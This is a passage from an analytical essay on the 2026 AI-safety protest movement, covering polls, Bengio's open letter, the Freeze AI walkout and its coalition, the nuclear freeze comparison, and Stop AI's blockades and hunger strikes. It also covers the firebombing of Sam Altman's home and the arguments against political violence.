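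Quinnipiac University got less dramatic results when it repeated a question it had asked in March. At the end of September, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Fear of extinction could have grown without affecting these answers, because the question was about daily life. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) does report growing worry in a poll of September 18–21. It also found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, so Cruz's alarm had not closed the gap between the parties. None of these results separates the effect of Coxon's post from that of the summer's hacking incidents.

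News coverage lasted longer than it does for most viral stories. In late September, Yoshua Bengio, Altman and Amodei all addressed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, and Bengio published his speech as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. CBS News was still interviewing him about the danger in late November, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Voters' priorities changed much less, and AI came last among the factors driving their votes in November. SmarterArticles describes people reading the warning, mentioning it to whoever was in the room, and then asking a chatbot to draft an email.

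### Bengio asks researchers to leave

On October 8 Bengio addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", published by the newsletter Transformer (*Bengio*, 2026). He tells those who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He admits that he dismissed the danger for years because he loved the work and needed to believe it was harmless. He thinks others may be doing the same, and quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who have accepted the race and only try to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

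Bengio argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He rejects the companies' argument that somebody worse would get there first, because he thinks no company or country is ready to build such systems safely. He also says researchers could go to LawZero instead, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

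So Bengio is also recruiting, and he says so openly enough that readers can allow for it. He concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than anyone outside. If a careful researcher leaves and is replaced by someone who never thinks about extinction, the next model may also be less safe, unless so many researchers leave that the company has to slow down, and nobody knows how many that would take.

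The events of September suggest another drawback to Bengio's advice. Coxon's resignation became a worldwide story largely because people who had not resigned backed him up. If everyone who agrees with Bengio follows his advice, nobody as senior as Hubinger will be left to confirm the next warning. A survey of the remaining staff would show much less worry, even if the models they were building had become more dangerous.

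## The Freeze AI walkout and coalitions with other causes

On October 20, 2026, twelve days after Bengio published his letter, students and activists across the United States walked out to demand a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable, the nonprofit that organised the walkout, was about two months old. Its founders are climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

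The walkout's organizers wanted people angry about jobs, electricity bills or surveillance to march alongside people afraid of extinction. Such a coalition could reach far more people than PauseAI does. But its members want different things, and a politician under pressure from all of them can choose which ones to satisfy.

### One slogan for several complaints

Irreplaceable wants ordinary Americans to decide how AI is used ("a say"), the economy to work for everyone ("a stake"), and nobody to develop AI that poses an existential risk ("a slowdown"). Its home page starts with jobs, children's safety and electricity bills and raises the existential danger later, roughly the order Engagious recommends. A visitor who scrolls down reaches the larger aim before the request for donations, so Irreplaceable isn't hiding it.

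Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* first quotes five people who work or worked at AI companies, including Evan Hubinger with his estimate of more than 10%, along with two senators. A promise not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profit appears below the quotes.

Irreplaceable prints Hubinger's number beside his warning, which is more careful than most campaign material. It treats Dario Amodei less fairly. It quotes his sentence about slowing the pace of improvement, but in the same essay he wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, so the quote is weak support for a freeze. The home page also claims that tech executives "openly admit they're building a doomsday machine" and don't care as long as the money keeps coming. Amodei and Altman have both said publicly that the danger worries them. Irreplaceable may disbelieve them, but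 they have not admitted that they don't care.

Activists who distrust AI companies are in an odd position when they rely on those companies' warnings. Evan Greer, who directs a digital rights group, said in Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but should take their warnings of danger seriously. This makes sense if admitting the danger hurts the person who does it, which is more often true of employees than of chief executives.

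It is also unclear what the marchers wanted to freeze. KQED described the demand as a pause in development while the public and Congress set limits. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) called it a national freeze. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported that the students wanted stronger regulations. A company could easily operate under stronger regulations but might not survive a pause in development.

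"Now" is also open to interpretation. Under Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, organisers will recruit supporters in 2026, agree on a shared federal agenda in 2027, press candidates in 2028 and get binding rules enacted by January 1, 2030. Anyone who takes Coxon's "end of the decade" literally should find this alarmingly slow.

### Who joined, and who stayed away

Irreplaceable at first listed 18 partners and later 22. Only three of the 22 campaign mainly about the dangers of advanced AI, and only one is a union. Most of the rest work on climate, youth voter turnout or other progressive causes.

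In March, a different mix of organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. More than 40 organisations have signed it.

| Kind of group | Signed the March declaration | Partners in the October walkout |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | National Nurses United |
| Religious and family groups | Congress of Christian Leaders, Institute for Family Studies | None |
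| Climate and environment | No dedicated group | Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Climate Defenders |
| Students and young people | Design It For Us | Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow, Campus Climate Network |
| AI risk | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI, Evitable | Humans in Control, Stop the AI Race, Evitable |

Only Evitable, the consumer group Public Citizen and the women's group UltraViolet appear on both lists. The declaration has the wider political range, including both the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. The walkout's partners include the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE, whose name refers to the immigration enforcement agency, but no conservative organisation. A Republican who fears superintelligence might well decide that the protest was not for them, which would widen the existing gap between the parties.

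The declaration could attract a range of signatories more easily, though, because organisations can sign a text without ever meeting, whereas people who march together have to tolerate placards they may disagree with.

Pull The Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led the "March Against The Machines" in London on December 5. Extinction Rebellion supplied the march's name and much of its theme. The marchers walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills reports that they demanded state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres, and that some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us".

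Pull The Plug says on its website that it wants to pull the plug on "a handful of AI billionaires" who make decisions for everyone else, not on AI itself. It also cites experts who worry about AI going rogue once essential infrastructure depends on it. If an elected government took over the companies' research and continued at the same speed, much of Pull The Plug's complaint would no longer apply, but someone who fears extinction would be almost as worried as before.

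### How many people walked out

About two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco on October 20, carrying signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". At SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City, the walkout drew dozens of students. KQED says activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses.

There seems to be no national count of participants. If each of the 50 places drew between 24 and 60 people, the total would be 1,200 to 3,000. One large rally in Boston or New York would raise that, but there may have been fewer rallies than places. Five of the 22 sites Irreplaceable listed before the day were campuses in the Boston area, but the Boston organisers planned a single gathering outside the Massachusetts State House.

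A broad coalition should above all be able to draw large crowds, but so far these coalitions haven't. National Nurses United alone has more than 200,000 members, and if one in a hundred had come, the walkout would have roughly doubled in size. An organisation may endorse a protest without asking its members to do anything. In London, the December march drew hundreds of people, no more than PauseAI had drawn two weeks earlier with a narrower demand. However, Irreplaceable had only two months to prepare the march and held it on a Tuesday.

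Ryan Dolinsky, a SUNY Purchase senior who joined the walkout, was concerned that AI would replace coding and other entry-level jobs. Zoe Marks, another senior, complained that people can no longer write basic essays without it. Today's models already write code and essays, so a freeze on developing better ones would do little about Marks's complaint and would only slow the trend that worries Dolinsky. The policy they marched for fits the fear of superintelligence much better than it fits their own concerns.

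### The nuclear freeze as a model

Irreplaceable tells supporters that experts called a nuclear freeze naive, that a million people then filled Central Park on June 12, 1982, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." It adds that people "walked out in 1982" and that it is now the supporters' turn. June 12 was a Saturday, so few of the people in Central Park can have walked out of work or school, but the nuclear freeze campaign is still sensible to study.

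The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, recommends the nuclear freeze campaign as a model for stopping the AI race. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because those required technical arguments and asked one side to give something up. Voters could support her proposal without having an opinion about warheads, and anyone who asked "What about the Russians?" could be told that the Russians would have to stop too.

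Activists took the nuclear freeze to voters before they took it to Congress. They put it on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts, and 59% approved it in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later ballots covered about a third of the American electorate, and the freeze won almost everywhere. Retired admirals, unions and Hollywood celebrities joined the campaign. The historian Henry Maar considers religious groups its most important backers and calls the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". Reagan's officials helped the campaign by frightening people. One said the country could recover from all-out nuclear war in two to four years.

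The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to the freeze. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze, but the Senate rejected it. Walter Mondale, who endorsed the freeze, lost 49 states in the 1984 presidential election. Tensions between the superpowers did not ease at once either. In the autumn of 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, American missiles began arriving in Western Europe, and a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet commanders.

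The freeze campaign probably helped change American policy. Reagan softened his language about nuclear war, his government returned to arms talks, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles, going further than a freeze. Historians disagree about how much credit the marchers deserve, because Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons and Mikhail Gorbachev had since come to power in Moscow. AI campaigners can fairly cite the freeze as a movement that failed to win its demand but still got some of what it wanted five years after the march.

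The nuclear freeze is an imperfect model for an AI freeze, first because an AI freeze would be harder to verify. Satellites could count missile silos, and seismographs could detect most underground nuclear tests. Inspectors enforcing an AI freeze would have to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one answering customers' questions. A company can also improve a model by changing its software, which satellites can't detect. The book's treaty therefore limits chips, and it is far more intrusive than anything Forsberg proposed.

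Forsberg's nuclear freeze needed only two governments to agree, because they owned nearly all the weapons. AI belongs to competing companies in several countries, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. Boston 25 News described the walkout's demand as a national freeze, which would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so it lacks the mutual commitment Forsberg relied on most. Humans in Control, one of the walkout's partners, does want a verifiable international agreement, but a passer-by couldn't learn from the slogan "Freeze AI Now" that companies abroad would have to stop too.

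Supporting a nuclear freeze in 1982 also didn't require voters to give up anything they used. Fewer new missiles meant lower military spending, while a freeze on AI might deprive voters of better medicines or a product they like. And after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, few people doubted that nuclear weapons could kill millions, whereas advocates of an AI freeze must first convince people that the danger is real.

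Local ballots look like the easiest part of the nuclear freeze campaign to copy. November's votes on data centres were about particular buildings, but campaigners could ask voters in a few districts a question like Forsberg's, such as whether the United States and China should both stop developing AI more powerful than today's. Campaigners would learn more from the result than from another poll, and they would have to accept it if they lost.

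### Will somebody else take over the movement?

A reader of PauseAI's 2026 funding appeal passed on an argument from a private group chat. The reader warned that people in the chat seemed hostile to stopping AI research in general, so the argument might be there mainly to discourage campaigners. It goes roughly like this:

1. Campaigners for a worldwide ban convince a great many people that somebody must act on AI.
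2. These campaigners are not especially good at politics.
3. Political support that no skilled politician or lobbyist controls soon attracts one who wants it.
4. The newcomers have other aims, and most supporters won't notice or mind the difference.
5. So the campaigners are really working for whatever the newcomers want.

The proposed precedent is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect the public from the railways. Some historians argue, and others dispute, that the railways learned to use it against their competitors. AI companies might do the same by setting up an industry self-regulation body and getting it a seat on the panel that decides which research to allow. The panel would then forbid everyone else's work and exempt the companies' own as "safety research". People who want to weaken the United States might also turn a movement against all dangerous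 AI into one against American AI, leaving China in the lead.

One reader thought this meant accepting extinction unless campaigners had a perfect plan, but the person who relayed the argument supports campaigning for a stop and was warning about the risk. Another reader objected, more convincingly, that even in the story about the captured panel, fewer companies are racing than with no rules, so it isn't obviously worse than doing nothing. The reply was that it could leave the surviving companies so powerful that good rules become harder to pass later. If so, the argument also counts against quiet lobbying for regulation, though perhaps less strongly, since a small private negotiation is harder for outsiders to take over than a crowd.

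PauseAI's representative accepted that the danger is real and that campaigners have to show their plan is better than doing nothing. She replied that a well-organised movement differs from a loose mass of people who share a grievance, and gave Occupy Wall Street as an example of the latter. PauseAI wants its demand drafted so precisely that any tampering would show. It wants power split between its leaders and its local groups, so that nobody can capture it by winning over a few people at the top. It also wants to train members to recognise the industry's tactics and to stay out of party politics.

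These are reasonable precautions for PauseAI, but it can't impose them on its allies. A director of PauseAI's Australian chapter estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. The director thinks there is a real danger that PauseAI will become a group that opposes AI in general. The chapter tries to prevent this by keeping its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. If someone raises data centres, volunteers stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction.

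"About half" is one volunteer's guess about one country. But PauseAI puts extinction first, so the share of people with other main concerns is surely higher in a coalition where three of the 22 partners specialise in AI risk. Such a coalition could lose its demand for a freeze even if no outsider tried to manipulate it. Suppose that in 2029 Congress offers a fund for displaced workers, cheaper electricity near data centres and strict rules on children's chatbots if the coalition drops the freeze. The nurses, climate groups and parents could accept in good faith because they would be getting what they marched for, and only the people who joined over extinction would lose.

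Something similar happened to the nuclear freeze. Three weeks after the House passed a freeze resolution, it voted to fund the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. Many members voted for both, which satisfied the marchers without restricting the weapons programme.

The best defence is probably for partners to decide early which demands they won't give up, and to publish them. Irreplaceable has scheduled its shared agenda for 2027. If that agenda commits every partner to oppose any law that exempts the largest developers, it will be harder to present an industry-run panel as a victory. Some partners may refuse to sign, and the AI-risk groups would be better off learning that in 2027 than in the last week of a negotiation.

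### The charge that the protests are manufactured

Critics have already accused the protesters of being a front. On September 17, protesters marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and then to San Francisco's City Hall to demand that officials declare an emergency over AI. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd at about two dozen. Leslie Eastman, a conservative blogger whose article appears in Welborn (2026), *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, wrote that the "carefully curated message and custom t-shirts" suggested something other than a grassroots movement.

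Two dozen printed T-shirts cost perhaps $500, which a few friends can raise. Anyone paying to create the appearance of a mass movement would presumably have paid for a larger crowd. Eastman was writing about the September march, not the October walkout, but Stop the AI Race was also a partner in the walkout, so the walkout is likely to face the same accusation.

A protest can be organised without being manufactured. Waging Nonviolence (2025) lists funding and networks among the things any movement needs to grow. A protest is fake if a hidden sponsor pays for it, or if the people there don't hold the views on their signs. The SUNY Purchase students don't fit that description. They talked about jobs and essays instead of repeating Irreplaceable's quotations about extinction, which suggests they weren't following a script. The Sunrise Movement's interest in AI also predates the September panic.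 Common Dreams (2026) reported that more than 30 student activists rallied at OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington on August 10, and that police arrested several of them. One activist at the rally spoke of jobs and clean drinking water.

No public evidence shows whether a wealthy backer paid for the walkout. Irreplaceable's home page lists no large donors, and the group collects donations through ActBlue, a platform that mostly serves Democrats and progressive causes. An American nonprofit that started in August 2026 won't normally have to file its first tax return until 2027, and the public version usually leaves out donors' names.

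More is known about some of Freeze AI's allies, including Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026 after earlier work interviewing AI researchers. The group describes itself as grassroots and directs its work at the general public, but it also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum to ask for donations, volunteers and introductions. Effective altruists are therefore helping to build part of this movement, as David Sacks has alleged. The post is public, though few of the students who walked out will have read it.

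The Pro-Human AI Coalition is better evidence of professional persuasion than T-shirts are. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced it two days before the San Francisco march. Its co-founders include the businessman Frank McCourt and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and it says it develops campaigns based on "messaging proven to move people from concern to action". The coalition publishes this information itself, and it isn't among the walkout's 22 partners.

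Election filings show large sums on both sides of the AI debate. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the industry-backed network Leading the Future declared no new donations in the latest quarter, while political action committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of funding. Those committees pay for election campaigns, and the filings don't connect them to the protests.

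Supporters of the nuclear freeze faced a similar accusation in 1982, when Reagan suggested that foreign agents had helped to stir up the movement. The FBI concluded the next year that the Soviet Union had tried to influence the movement but did not control it. Without waiting for an investigation, Irreplaceable could publish a list of everyone who has given it more than, say, $5,000, and ask its partners to do the same.

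## Stop AI, hunger strikes and the question of violence

Stop AI is a small group. About 20 people came to San Francisco's City Hall in the summer of 2026 when it announced that one of its organisers was going to jail. Matthew Hall, its interim leader, had told KALW (2025) that Stop AI is nonviolent and wants a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence. Its members have deliberately broken the law at OpenAI's offices since 2024.

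### Blockades and a jury

Stop AI members blocked the road outside one OpenAI office on September 12, 2024, and the entrance to another on September 24 and October 21, according to the group's event page. Two co-founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, planned to plead necessity at their trial, arguing that they had to act because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone".

On February 22, 2025, protesters chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*, police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain. The blockade probably kept few engineers from working because it was a Saturday.

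Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old former college professor, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. The AI scientist Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness, but the jury convicted her of four misdemeanours, including trespass and unlawful assembly. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed one of the four, interfering with a business, on First Amendment grounds. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, though her lawyer expected her to serve seven, and told her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

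She reported to jail in August. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) overlooks Reichstadter, who had already been in jail awaiting trial. KQED reported that he had allegedly broken a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

Necessity is a hard defence for protesters to win. In California a defendant has to show, among other things, that there was an emergency, that there was no adequate legal alternative, and that a reasonable person would have thought the act necessary to prevent the harm. A juror could agree with Russell about extinction and still conclude that the protesters could have protested lawfully a few feet away. Blocking the door also would not have stopped OpenAI from training its next model.

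Kaufmyn now wants to put more pressure on City Hall because she thinks legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies. She is especially hopeful about the president of the board of supervisors, who once came to her divorce party.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

In early September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to press the company to stop developing ever more powerful AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. They asked only that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, say publicly that the company would stop releasing its most advanced models if the other leading companies did the same.

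Trazzi gave up after about a week for health reasons and Sheremet after a little over two. Reichstadter lasted 30 days. Anthropic did not stop, and Google DeepMind made no such commitment. In January 2026 Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed. His statement is close to what the London strikers wanted, but it doesn't commit him to anything, and there is no good evidence that they influenced it.

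The London demand was still the better one. Anthropic would have had to stop alone while its rivals carried on, whereas Hassabis could have made the conditional promise asked of him without losing ground to competitors. Such a promise also helps the companies out of the prisoner's dilemma they say they are in, because each company that makes it gives the others less reason to keep racing.

### How disruption is supposed to persuade

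The protesters' simplest hope is that disruption will get attention. A reporter who ignores a leaflet may cover protesters chaining a door shut. Attention is arguably what this cause lacks most, since many more people believe in the danger than rank it among their top issues.

Protesters also show that they are sincere. Listeners may suspect that AI leaders' warnings are marketing, but Kaufmyn has no product to sell and went to jail. That should make listeners more confident that she is sincere, but not that she is right, because people have gone hungry for bad causes too. A hunger strike also puts pressure on people regardless of the argument. An Anthropic employee who walks past a hunger striker each morning may want to give in out of pity, whatever she thinks of his reasons.

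In the radical flank effect, a group with extreme tactics makes its milder allies look reasonable. On this theory, Stop AI could help PauseAI, which holds lawful marches, even if nobody likes Stop AI.

### What the experiments found

In six experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested how extreme tactics affect support for the movements that use them. Participants learned about protesters who used either moderate tactics or more extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. Participants thought the extreme tactics immoral and identified less with the protesters who used them, largely regardless of their own politics.

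In 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, and some also read about a radical one. The radical group raised support for the moderate one by making it look less radical.

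Only radical tactics, not a radical agenda, had this effect. This counts against the idea that Stop AI helps PauseAI simply by demanding a permanent ban instead of a pause. It is also some evidence against the claim by Holly Elmore's defenders that extreme positions make milder ones acceptable.

The best evidence from a real protest comes from Social Change Lab, which surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the survey had no control group, and a United Nations climate summit that month may also have affected support. The Climate Emergency Fund has funded both Social Change Lab and Just Stop Oil.

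These results fit together if extreme tactics cost the group that uses them and help its moderate allies. It is less clear that AI campaigners would get the same benefit:

- Almost everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil and many people already knew Friends of the Earth. Most Americans have probably heard of neither Stop AI nor PauseAI, so they can't compare the two.
- A motorway closure affects thousands of drivers. A locked office on a Saturday affects hardly anyone, which limits the anger and also the news coverage.
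- None of the studies tested a hunger strike, which harms nobody except the striker, so the backlash that Feinberg and colleagues found may not apply to it.
- They measured support, whereas a campaign about an issue of low salience might accept losing some support if many more people started thinking about the issue.

The last point is the best argument for Stop AI's approach, but Gazetteer SF reported that two years of blockades had drawn only scattered media attention. Coxon reached far more people with seven posts, without breaking any law.

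### The co-founder Stop AI reported to the police

In November 2025 Stop AI announced that it had expelled Kirchner. It said that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The member feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI told the police and warned the companies' security staff. It said it knew of no specific threat and was worried that he might harm himself.

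OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on November 21. Kirchner missed a court hearing the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*, which summarises other outlets' reports. The allegations against him come mainly from Stop AI, and none of the reports connects him to an attack on anyone at an AI company.

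The group handled this well. It told the police and the companies it was campaigning against that one of its founders might be dangerous. It had strong reason to expel him quietly instead, since its members were due in court that week and wanted a jury to see them as peaceful.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, police say, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) names the suspect as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges.

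Prosecutors say he acted out of opposition to AI. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a document titled "Your Last Warning" that officers allegedly found on him. Its author called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and admitted trying to kill one chief executive. The federal complaint also cites his writing about "our impending extinction".

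His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" and blamed a mental health crisis, according to The Washington Times (2026). By July she was saying that he had been in acute psychosis, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Psychosis would not rule out a political motive, and no court had ruled on either by then. The preliminary hearing was set for August 19.

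Some claims that circulated afterwards have not been established. Fortune (2026) reported that gunfire two days later was a second attack on Altman's home. But OpenAI said the incident was unrelated to him, and Gizmodo reported that the first suspects had left jail while the investigation continued. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police also looked for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might be an accomplice, though the call is weak evidence of that.

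Both protest groups condemned the attack. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Stop AI said that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody involved had been associated with it. PauseAI had more to explain, because the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call for violence, and that moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. He held no role and attended no events. Reporters still wanted answers from both groups, as the headline of Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) shows. In Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's experiments, the moderate group benefited from the contrast with a more radical one, but participants had not read that the two might be connected.

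### Must believers condone violence?

Some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring the attack, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported. Others made a nearly opposite charge, that anyone who fears extinction and condemns violence is a coward or a liar. Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One person wrote, "Have the courage of your convictions or STFU". Their argument goes roughly like this:

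1. People who warn about extinction believe that AI developers are going to kill everyone.
2. Violence is justified when it is needed to stop a killer.
3. Attacking AI developers would stop them.
4. Nothing else would stop them in time.
5. So people who warn about extinction must either condone violence or not believe their own warnings.

Many people who warn about extinction would reject the first step, because they put the risk at 10% or 25%. But even a 10% chance of killing everyone is far worse than any ordinary murder, so if the other steps were sound, the conclusion would still be hard to avoid.

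The third step is much weaker. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that no single person or company is essential to the race. If Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, its owners would replace him, and if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed. In Yudkowsky's view, stopping 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however certain the parent is of the diagnosis.

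But "slightly later" is a concession, since many campaigners want a pause in order to gain time. Someone desperate could decide that a few extra months justify a crime. So Yudkowsky also needs his other practical point, that violent movements lose the support of the public and politicians. An international ban depends on that support, so an attack that delayed one company by a month could ruin the chance of a treaty.

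There is decent evidence that violence hurts a cause, but it comes from other kinds of conflict. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 large campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Those campaigns were trying to overthrow governments or end occupations, and the violent ones may have started under harder conditions. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's results complicate the claim, because the radical tactics they studied included violence and the moderate group still gained support. A campaigner who opposes violence only because it would discredit the cause is relying on an empirical claim that could be wrong.

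The fourth step is also doubtful. Governments have not yet banned superintelligence, but more than 70 British politicians asked for a ban in September 2026, which is evidence against the claim that lawful methods are hopeless. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked what happens if the authorities refuse to act. Another replied that anyone who can't win a vote against the American government is unlikely to defeat it by force.

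The second step is moral. Mowshowitz says that violence would be wrong even if it worked, and most people agree with him about most causes. The usual exception is defending someone from an attacker, where the person who gets hurt poses an immediate threat. An engineer who writes a small part of a system that might become dangerous in a later version is far from posing such a threat. A high enough death toll doesn't make everyone a fair target either. Many people sincerely believe that abortion kills children but would never attack a doctor, and hardly anyone concludes that they are lying about their belief.

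The same reasoning could also justify attacks on critics of AI. Someone who thinks AI will soon cure cancer could call every campaigner for a pause a mass killer, and Mowshowitz says some enthusiasts have done so. Gary Marcus reported that an investor had called for violence against him.

Critics have a better argument against Yudkowsky in particular. In 2023 he wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The engineer John Alioto called this violent rhetoric in a debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, who disagreed. Yudkowsky answers that lawful force is different because people know the rules and can avoid it, just as taxpayers can avoid prison by paying their taxes. Most people accept that police may use force where vigilantes may not. The comparison is weaker for a country that never signed an AI treaty, since it had no part in making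 the law being enforced. But that is an objection to a particular foreign policy, and supporting that policy doesn't commit Yudkowsky to approving of firebombing by an individual.

### What speakers owe to unstable listeners

If one person in every ten million is close to violence, a warning that reaches 50 million people will reach five of them. The speaker can easily forget that these five are listening, because the speaker will never meet them and knows nobody who would react as they do.

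One proposed way to prevent violence is to stop talking about the end of humanity. Tech Policy Press argues more mildly that less apocalyptic language would reduce the danger, and notes that fear of catastrophe can drive people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, which is probably true. But if the warnings are right, silence could lead to far more deaths than it prevents. The rule would also have silenced Sam Altman. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls that he wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Silence wouldn't remove every motive for violence either, since the same newsletter mentions shots fired at an Indianapolis councillor's home over a data centre.

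Mowshowitz thinks people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should say so, but should stop calling developers murderers or saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves, even if they think those words are accurate. This limits how frank people can be, but the limit is justified. People can check and dispute a claim about what a technology would do, and calling its developers murderers adds only an idea of what they deserve.

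Carelessly giving a date for human extinction, or calling it almost certain, adds to the risk of violence, because someone who is sure that everyone will be dead by 2030 has little reason to fear a 20-year prison sentence.

Speakers can also tell frightened people what to do. PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful movements protect against "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". That is plausible, but if the charges are true, the suspect had access to PauseAI's own server for two years and attacked anyway. Nobody can count the people PauseAI has calmed, so the theory may still be right on average.

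Anyone who knows that a particular person is in trouble should do more than choose their words carefully. Warning a member about one ambiguous message is reasonable moderation, since a public server gets many odd messages and few of their writers are dangerous. But when someone talks of violence and also seems unwell, those who know should speak to them privately and, if that doesn't help, call the police. Journalists have duties too. After the second incident, the *San Francisco Standard* published Altman's address and a photograph of his house in an article about people attacking it.
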